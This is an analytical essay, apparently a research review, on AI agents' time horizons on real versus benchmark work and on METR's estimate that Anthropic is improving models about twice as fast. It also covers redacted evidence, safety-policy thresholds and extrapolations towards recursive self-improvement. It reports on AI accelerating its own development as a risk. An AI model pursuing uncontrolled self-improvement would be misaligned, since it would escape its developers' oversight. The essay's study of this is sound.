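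In interviews, researchers still criticised the agents' judgment and complained about "AI slop". They said that people had come up with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex had helped generate key insights for pretraining GPT-6.2 Astra. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. One researcher had "no confidence" that they would keep their advantage over the agents in coming up with ideas.

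### Naam's argument that real horizons are minutes long

Naam argues that data from OpenAI and Google contradict the best-known charts of AI progress. His Google data come from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, which describes how Google built and tested the model. A benchmark needs tasks that a program can mark as passed or failed, and he thinks this favors tidy work even within computer science. He credits METR with understanding the problem and trying to improve its tests.

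Naam's comparison uses an 80% success rate. For the models the companies were using, the time horizons expected from benchmarks are 33 times as long as the horizon on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as the horizon on Google's. He makes the same comparison with AI 2027, a well-known scenario of very fast AI progress, and gets ratios of 111 and 114. A separate comparison with the best models available on 1 September gives 133 and 177.

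The long horizons in these ratios are extrapolations from ECI scores to METR's scale, not METR measurements. Naam's figure for 1 September is 26.7 hours, or 1,602 minutes. Dividing it by 133 gives about 12 minutes for OpenAI, and by 177 gives about 9 minutes for Google. If the ratios of 33 and 41 also use these 12- and 9-minute figures, the benchmark horizons are about 6.6 hours for OpenAI's model and 6.2 hours for Google's.

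OpenAI's published rates allow a rough check of the 12 minutes. With the standard formula, which Alexander Barry sets out in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), two points are enough to determine a curve. The rates for the two October bands, 46% and 35%, give a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 13 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. This supports Naam's claim that the 80% horizon is a matter of minutes. However, the 16 minutes is an extrapolation far below the shorter of the two bands, and rounding in the percentages alone could move it to anywhere from 13 to 21 minutes.

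METR's figure of 27 hours is about 12 times the 50% horizon on this curve. At an 80% success rate, METR's horizon is about 20 times as long as the curve's, if it is one-fifth of METR's 50% horizon, as in the 2025 paper. There is a large gap at both success rates, but Naam's choice of 80% makes it look larger. An 80% rate is the better standard for work that nobody will check, but 50% may be more relevant for researchers who start several agents and review the results.

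The ratio also overstates how much harder the real work is. Fithian and Nguyen found that METR's earlier tasks barely get harder for AI as the time they take humans rises from 2 to 30 minutes. If OpenAI's work has a similar flat stretch, a model with a 12-minute horizon is nearly as capable as one with a 30-minute horizon, and 6.6 hours is only 13 times as long as 30 minutes. The exact ratio means little because, in that range, a small change in success rate can produce a large change in horizon.

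In October, Google DeepMind's safety and security report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) concluded that some components of AI R&D are becoming automated but that people remain involved. This is consistent with agents reliably completing only short tasks, but also with their reliably completing much longer ones, since people can stay involved in work that agents could finish without them.

### Three objections to the comparison

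Naam's essay considers three objections: ECI may be the wrong measure, Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies he has data for, and some of the tasks researchers delegate may be impossible.

The objection to ECI is a good reason to doubt the ratios of 133 and 177. They were calculated with an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, while METR's own measurements on TH2 imply one of about five and a half hours for the best public models. The objection is weak against the ratio of 33, because replacing the ECI estimate of 6.6 hours with five and a half hours only lowers that ratio to about 27. METR's measurements have problems too, but they don't depend on ECI, and using them still leaves most of the gap.

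A lead by Anthropic would also matter mainly for the larger ratios, which compare the best models from any company with work at OpenAI and Google. For the ratios of 33 and 41, Naam compares each company's work with an estimate for the model that company was using, so another company's lead is irrelevant. Agents could still do far better on real work at Anthropic, and OpenAI's figures would then be a poor guide to the industry.

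The published evidence can't settle this question. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI R&D work in August, up from under 1% in February. The Rundown AI explains that "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and that the estimate weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. OpenAI counts only tasks that agents finish without intervention, so a task that Claude mostly completed but a person had to finish could count under Anthropic's measure but not under OpenAI's. Anthropic's 26% is also a share of all its AI R&D work, while OpenAI's 46% is a share of the tasks that researchers chose to delegate. A better answer would require more detailed data, and Naam complains that Anthropic hasn't released data as detailed as OpenAI's.

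The third objection seems the most important. Researchers may ask an agent to fix a bug that isn't there, reproduce a result that was a fluke, or use data the agent can't open. No model could succeed at these tasks. METR looks for faulty tasks and removes them, as it did in January, but nobody screens researchers' requests in advance.

Even a small share of impossible tasks has a large effect on an 80% horizon. If one task in five is impossible, an otherwise perfect agent succeeds on only 80% of tasks. The next table shows the results of removing invented shares of impossible tasks and fitting the curve again, assuming the share is the same in both time bands and both months.

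| Share of tasks assumed impossible | 50% horizon, March | 50% horizon, October | 80% horizon, March | 80% horizon, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 10% | 1 hour | 3 hours | 15 minutes | 26 minutes |
| 20% | 1 hour 12 minutes | 4 hours 8 minutes | 19 minutes | 44 minutes |

If 20% of the tasks are impossible, the October horizon at 80% success is nearly three times as long as in the first row, but still only about a seventh of the five and a half hours implied by METR's results. Impossible tasks could therefore explain a good part of the gap, but probably not all of it. The share of impossible tasks can't be much higher than 20% in every kind of work, because agents succeeded at 79% of the monitoring tasks.

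Naam also claims that the gap is growing. He reports that from June to October, the 80% horizon on OpenAI's work grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. The first row of the table is consistent with this, since the 80% horizon hardly moved between March and October. But over the same months the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, doubling about every five months. If 20% of the tasks were impossible, it doubled about every 3.9 months, close to METR's 3.6. Two points in each month are too few for a proper trend, and the kinds of tasks changed. Still, slow growth at 80% is weak evidence that agents are improving slowly, because failures that no model could avoid lower the 80% horizon more than the 50% horizon.

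### Whose hours are they?

Part of the gap may arise because METR and OpenAI measure human time differently. METR bases its scale on people who are new to a project. OpenAI refers only to the time "a human would take", which most naturally suggests one of its own researchers, who knows the code.

In the small test by Kwa and colleagues on METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers. If the same ratio applied to the new tasks, METR's 50% horizon of 27 hours would be 1.5 to 5.4 hours for someone who knew the project. That range includes the 50% horizon of 2 hours 13 minutes from OpenAI's October figures. METR's 80% horizon of five and a half hours would become 18 to 66 minutes, and only the low end of that range is close to the 12 or 16 minutes for OpenAI's work.

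This could account for the whole gap at 50% success, but at 80% it comes close only if the ratio is near 18. The ratio is uncertain because it comes from a handful of tasks at one organisation. For TH2, METR looked for specialists who may need less time to catch up than the earlier contractors did, so the right correction could be smaller. And OpenAI's classifier may have estimated times for a newcomer after all. Ordinary inaccuracy in the timings is a less promising explanation, because even the large systematic error that ErnestScribbler tested changes METR's horizons only by a factor of 2.3, far less than the 12-fold or 20-fold gap.

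Missing context also makes agents fail. A researcher who types a two-line request may leave out that the team tried the obvious fix last month, or that another group depends on the old behaviour. A colleague would know this or ask. In OpenAI's figures on interventions, many tasks succeeded after a person stepped in, which fits this explanation. But the figures don't show whether the person supplied a fact, corrected a mistake or did the hard part.

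### Would anyone use the result?

An automatically scored benchmark checks whether work passes its tests, but a researcher needs work they can build on, which is a stricter standard. SWE-bench, for example, gives agents real problems from open-source software projects and runs automatic tests on their solutions. METR found in March 2026 that project maintainers would not accept many of the solutions that pass. Code can pass every test and still be hard to read, repeat code that exists elsewhere, or break something the tests don't cover.

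Stricter standards would explain the whole gap only if OpenAI's researchers rejected a little under half of the passing results in the first band and a little over half in the second. That would bring the predicted 86% and 78% down to 46% and 35%. METR's finding makes such rejection rates conceivable, but it concerns open-source maintainers and different tasks. It also isn't clear that OpenAI's classifier applies a standard as strict as a maintainer's. If it counted a task as a success once the code ran, stricter standards would explain little of the gap.

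### Messier and harder tasks

Real work is also messier than a test, and models do worse on METR's messier tasks. Kinniment and colleagues found that models also do somewhat worse on METR's costlier tasks. That drop is far smaller than a twelvefold difference in horizon, but even the costlier tasks are probably tidier than a typical request inside OpenAI.

Gaps this large are not unusual between different types of work. METR has found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software tasks, partly because models perceive screens poorly. Compared with METR's tasks, OpenAI's include more of some things agents do well, such as monitoring, and more of some things they do badly.

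Researchers also change what they delegate as agents improve, which can lower the overall success rate. Suppose, hypothetically, that agents succeed at 80% of routine tasks and 20% of hard ones, all of the same length. If the share of routine tasks falls from 60% to 30%, the overall success rate falls from 56% to 38%, even though the agents are as good as before. The first OpenAI post reports that researchers delegated more high-level and longer tasks over time. Sorting tasks by how long they take humans accounts for the change in length, but not for other changes in difficulty.

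If the tasks within each band also became harder, agents improved more than the rise from 23% to 46% suggests. The Rundown AI raises the possibility that researchers became better at choosing which tasks to hand over, in which case the rise would overstate the improvement. Both could have happened. Neither explains the gap with METR very well, because researchers can keep tasks they expect an agent to fail, which should raise the success rate.

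These explanations overlap, so their effects can't simply be multiplied. If a maintainer rejected a change because the agent lacked context, that failure would count towards two of them. The different meanings of an hour and the stricter standard for success seem the strongest candidates, because either could account for most of the gap under plausible assumptions. OpenAI could test the first of these fairly easily by running its classifier on tasks for which METR has already timed people. If the classifier estimated that a task METR lists at eight hours would take a person one hour, much of the gap would come from the difference between the two scales.

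## What do these measurements say about how fast AI is speeding up AI research?

Kinniment and colleagues show that public models can complete longer and longer research tasks. AI research speeds up only if researchers get more done as a result, and if new models then improve faster. The gain can shrink at each step, because research also needs computing power, time to run experiments, and people to decide what to try. METR has studied these later steps in experiments with people and, from August to October 2026, in an investigation at Anthropic.

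### From faster coding to faster progress

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI R&D into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. It notes that benchmarks mainly cover software engineering, and that it is unclear how directly better scores make researchers more productive. One reason for doubt is that OpenAI found low success rates on its own researchers' tasks.

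Even if agents do the coding well, the rest of a researcher's work may take as long as before. In a July 2026 note, METR (2026) used a standard economic formula to estimate a researcher's uplift, U, when AI speeds up only coding:

U = [β g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

Here β is the share of time the researcher spent coding before AI, g is how many times faster coding has become, and σ measures how easily extra code can substitute for other work, such as thinking and reading. The next table applies the formula to an invented researcher who spent 40% of their time coding before AI.

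| σ | Uplift if coding is 8 times faster | Uplift if coding takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (code can't replace other work) | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 2.3 | no limit |
| 2 | 3.8 | no limit |

At σ = 0, instant coding raises output only 1.7-fold, because the researcher still has to do the other 60% of the work. With a higher σ, the researcher can partly replace careful thought with many quick experiments. METR doesn't know which value is right for AI research, so it tested a range.

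According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. METR's *Notes*, a list of its staff's informal papers, says Thomas Kwa, who wrote the July note, argued from this that coding agents alone plausibly make Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. The speedup in coding itself may not be eightfold, because researchers may also have changed how much of the day they spend coding. When the formula accounts for that change, it gives the invented researcher an uplift of 2.2 to 2.3 whether σ is 0.5, 1 or 2.

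Kwa's conclusion therefore depends less on σ than on how useful the code is. Anthropic itself calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. If useful code had grown only fourfold, the uplift at σ = 1 would be about 1.7.

A claim that AI progress is twice as fast is much stronger than a claim that researchers work twice as fast, because progress also depends on other inputs. The essay *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that a 1.6-fold speed-up in engineering raises overall AI progress only 1.15- to 1.2-fold. Engineering is just part of researchers' labour, and better algorithms also require computing power for experiments. Better algorithms account for perhaps 60 to 80% of progress, and the rest comes from larger training runs and more spending on data. If the rest continued at its old pace, algorithms would have to improve about 2.3 to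 2.7 times as fast for overall progress to double.

### Trials with people

In METR's first trial of AI tools, between February and June 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they used AI. METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) rounds this figure to 20%. The tools in that trial are now long out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools, but by February 2026 it considered the results unreliable.

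METR gave two reasons. Some developers refused to take part or withheld certain tasks because they expected AI to speed up that work. If AI would halve the time a developer needs for five tasks and make no difference to five others, and the developer withholds the first five, the trial finds no effect. Many developers had also started running several agents at once. If three two-hour tasks finish during the same two hours, timing each task separately hides most of the gain. METR concluded that newer models did speed developers up materially, probably by more than the raw data showed.

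METR's note *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on 30 November 2026, describes a pilot with a different design. Everyone uses AI to work on the same task, and only the model each person uses is assigned at random. Participants therefore never have to work without AI and can't choose which tasks to include.

In the pilot, participants used either Opus 4.6 or Fable 5, a newer Anthropic model. They had eight hours of active work to speed up a script for fine-tuning, which is extra training that adapts an existing model to a particular use. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast.

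This is the uplift from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5, and the pilot had no group working without AI. If people with Opus 4.6 were already twice as fast as they would have been alone, people with Fable 5 would be about 3.6 times as fast as people without AI. The uplift is also measured in hours of human attention, so the calendar time saved could be larger or smaller.

A speed-up measured this way can look large even when the results differ little, because optimisation usually gets harder once the easy savings are gone. If, hypothetically, the Opus 4.6 group had cut the script's running time by 50% after 4.4 hours and by 52% after eight, a model that saved two more percentage points would count as 1.8 times faster. Speeding up a script is also the kind of work models do best, so the speed-up on a whole research project could be much smaller. The pilot is better evidence that the design works than that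 researchers in general now work 1.8 times as fast.

People's own estimates are higher. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Its May survey on AI use (METR, 2026) tried to separate speed, or how much less time a task takes, from value, or what a person's team or leadership would find valuable. An engineer who uses AI to build a week's worth of charts in an hour works much faster, but may add little value if nobody needed the charts.

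Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains how strong such claims are. On one straightforward reading, a fourfold gain means Anthropic would do equally well without AI if its technical staff could fit four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, into every hour. According to the essay, it is very unlikely that Anthropic's models were providing a gain this large.

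### METR's investigation at Anthropic

METR's most direct evidence on whether models are improving faster comes from its assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took roughly two and a half full-time-equivalent staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed around 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. It saw scores for unreleased models but did not try those models or ask to.

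METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

Most of METR's team concluded that, in October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Press reports made broader claims, such as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), which says that Anthropic is developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's conclusion is about tasks with clear results, and METR considers the link to broader real-world ability uncertain.

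The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points on it 1.9 times as fast as before. METR's other analyses gave a wide range of results.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models on AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times | 1.5 to 2.8 (95% interval) |
| The same models, with other analysis choices | – | 1.1 to 2.9 |
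| Models from all developers | 1.4 times | – |
| METR's overall judgment, including redacted evidence | about 2 times | 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. As Brinsa explains, the estimate also depends on the assumed distribution of task difficulty, and METR found that most alternatives fit the data about equally well. The range of 1.1 to 2.9 is therefore a better guide to what AECI can show.

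METR has two possible explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but by October 2026 it thinks AI accounted for most of the increase, perhaps 80%. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its old level. METR says the 80% figure is a guess with substantial uncertainty, and Anthropic's staff disagree with each other about AI's share.

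One researcher told METR, plausibly, that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI's help they now try far more of them. But another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Bot Mutiny reports METR's finding that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although researchers saw "signs of life". So far, the gain seems to come mainly from people doing more research with AI's help.

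A new training method can also speed up progress without any help from AI. Epoch AI, for example, attributed the speed-up it found on public measures to reasoning models. A similar change inside Anthropic would raise the AECI trend just as AI labour would.

### What Anthropic redacted

METR was able to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence for them. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions cover key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

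Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. METR noted that readers have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

The redactions limit what outsiders can learn from METR's estimate, but they aren't evidence that it is wrong, because METR controlled its own methods and conclusions. Readers who trust METR can take "about twice as fast" as the judgment of people who saw much more data, while others have to rely largely on AECI, which is compatible with almost no acceleration or with nearly a tripling. Seeing the hidden evidence might not settle the question, since METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

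### Public models alone, and with internal ones

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that from Anthropic's public models alone, one could argue that Mythos was a one-time jump and that the rate of progress otherwise stayed the same. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) He thinks the internal models rule this out. Including them raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times, which Anthropic had published with an earlier model, to METR's 1.9 times.

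Later models are important for telling a lasting speedup from a one-time jump. Suppose a developer's models used to gain 15 points a year and then gained 30 in a single year. The pace may have doubled, or a larger kind of model may have added 15 points at once while everything else continued as before. After a second year, the total gain would be 60 points if the pace had doubled, but only 45 if there had been one jump. METR gets some of these later results from internal models before the public can see them.

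The date METR plots for each model also matters. It used the day the model became available to most Anthropic employees, because from then on the model could help with research. Outsiders see only the release, which can come much later. Claude Mythos 5.2 gives an idea of the delay. METR (2026) evaluated a snapshot that the Anthropic assessment lists as an unreleased model called "Model 3 Early". METR recorded its observations on 23 September, and they became public on 9 November, almost seven weeks later. At 1.9 times the old pace, seven weeks bring as much progress as about three months did before.

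The internal models make a pure jump unlikely, but a jump with a smaller change in pace is still possible. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, replots METR's AECI graph in several ways. A jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate fits the data quite well. Starting the faster trend ten weeks later, to allow time for Mythos to influence new models, gives 1.69 times the earlier rate. dprkay guesses that the pace is now about double the old rate but was closer to 1.5 times for much of 2026.

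That delay is a problem for METR's trend line. A new model can't speed up progress on the day researchers get it, because they have to learn to use it and then train something with the results. If the faster trend really began in October 2025, Mythos can't have started it, so the cause must be earlier models such as Opus 4.5 or something other than AI. This agrees with METR's view that non-AI factors mattered in late 2025. It also makes a gradual change during 2026 more believable than a sudden doubling of speed.

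dprkay raises other doubts. The errors in the scores are large, so the apparent change in slope could partly be noise. Benchmark designers also respond to new models and developers respond to new benchmarks, which may make AECI look straighter than real progress. And two of the 11 researchers METR quoted mentioned hiring, while a third favoured an explanation that Anthropic redacted, described only as a "non-AI factor".

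Time horizons can't settle this. dprkay assumes that a steady rise in AECI corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon. If so, doubling the AECI rate would halve the horizon's doubling time. METR measured a doubling time of 4.3 months for models since 2023, which would fall to a little over two months, at the very edge of the interval around METR's November estimate of 3.6 months. A 1.4-fold speed-up would give about three months, well inside that interval. METR's trend also averages over a longer period, so it would show only part of a recent change.

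### Will the acceleration feed on itself?

If AI has already doubled the pace of progress, better models may raise it again. Suppose the first new generation of models takes 12 months, and each generation makes research 1.5 times as fast as before. The next generations then take 8 months, 5.3 months and 3.6 months, and in theory an unlimited number would arrive within three years. But if each generation also needs 1.5 times as much research as the last, the two effects cancel and every generation takes 12 months. If each needs twice as much research as the last, each generation takes longer than the one before.

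Ajeya Cotra writes in the subtitle of her essay on the METR report that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. Mowshowitz similarly extrapolates to full recursive self-improvement in less than a year, and considers the situation grim. He wasn't surprised by the doubling and changed his expectations only slightly, though he notes that others had predicted much less. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

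Mowshowitz gives weight to METR's finding that no bottleneck has yet appeared. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, writes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding, so outsiders can't tell which bottlenecks METR considered or how close they were.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks METR's report is strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI R&D sooner than he had believed, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating until superintelligence. Such continued acceleration would require the feedback loop, in which better models do more research and that research produces better models, to stay strong even if the supply of computing power stops growing.

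The report shows that a moderate rise in ECI has brought a large increase in useful research labour, much more than he expected. That labour has roughly doubled the pace of research without a matching acceleration in compute, so he rejects the strongest form of the bottleneck objection, that extra labour achieves little unless compute growth speeds up too. But compute could still become the limit later, which he always considered the most plausible form of the objection. Some new algorithms may also work only in larger training runs, so researchers would need more compute to find or use them.

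Davidson makes a smaller change to his view of how much extra research improves models. Some of the recent acceleration came from progress getting easier, for instance through reinforcement learning, rather than from researchers putting in more effort. If AI caused less of the speed-up than METR thinks, more of it must have come from progress getting easier. So anyone who accepts that progress has sped up has to become more optimistic about some part of the loop in which AI speeds up research and research improves AI.

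His caution seems better supported than the one-year extrapolation. The estimate of a doubling is uncertain, and it can't show whether the next doubling will be easier or harder. But Davidson doesn't find the slower outcome reassuring. He expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast, even if that progress doesn't keep accelerating, and he thinks the world couldn't handle that.

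Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, says that the report also led many people, including the AI Futures Project, to reconsider their timelines, but that there are many sceptics.

### What the evidence decides in practice

Estimates of the pace matter for Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes two conditions that the policy's July 2026 version sets for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". First, Anthropic must observe or expect progress in overall capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI R&D. Second, AI must plausibly be the cause, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs. Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the filing US companies make before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" this threshold,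 and Cotra thinks it already has.

METR's central estimate is so close to the threshold that small differences in definition could determine whether it has been met. The policy refers to overall capabilities, while METR measured progress on well-specified tasks. The policy also compares the current pace with the fastest sustained rate, and METR's comparison period may have been unusually slow for Anthropic, which would overstate the speed-up. But AI may already have been helping in 2025, so the pace without AI could have been slower than METR's baseline. If only AI's own share counts, the pace is about 1.8 times the old one on METR's central figures. Cotra's reading is reasonable, but other readings are also consistent with the public evidence.

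In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic was less confident in this assessment than before, because its most concrete task-based tests had begun to saturate. According to Brinsa, the private version of the report put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

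Nobody can measure the pace of research precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2, but a threshold can put them on opposite sides. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR once needed much less evidence beyond capability tests to answer such questions. In November 2025, it could argue from a model's time horizon that the model was too weak to make researchers ten times faster. Tests can still support a weaker claim of this kind. METR judged Mythos 5.2 to be substantially better than an earlier model, Fable 5.1, on verifiable tasks, based mainly on the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun and information from Anthropic. METR was uncertain, but thought Mythos 5.2 probably couldn't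 fully automate AI R&D.

A model doesn't have to automate all AI research to double its pace, however. In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because it overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. METR also considered the report's staff survey weak evidence because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions.

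As Cotra describes Anthropic's policy, whether the company has met it depends on what Anthropic itself observes or expects. METR's tests don't decide this. When METR evaluated Opus 5.5 in September, it asked whether AI was dramatically accelerating research at Anthropic, but said it did not mean to verify compliance with any threshold.

Chan and colleagues suggest ways to track automation that rely less on test scores. Companies could record how researchers spend their time, how many researchers they employ, how they divide their compute, and how they split their research budget between computing and staff. Some of this is commercially sensitive, so Chan and colleagues recommend that companies report it confidentially to governments. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part midway, before METR reached any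 conclusion. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the company and read the full report.
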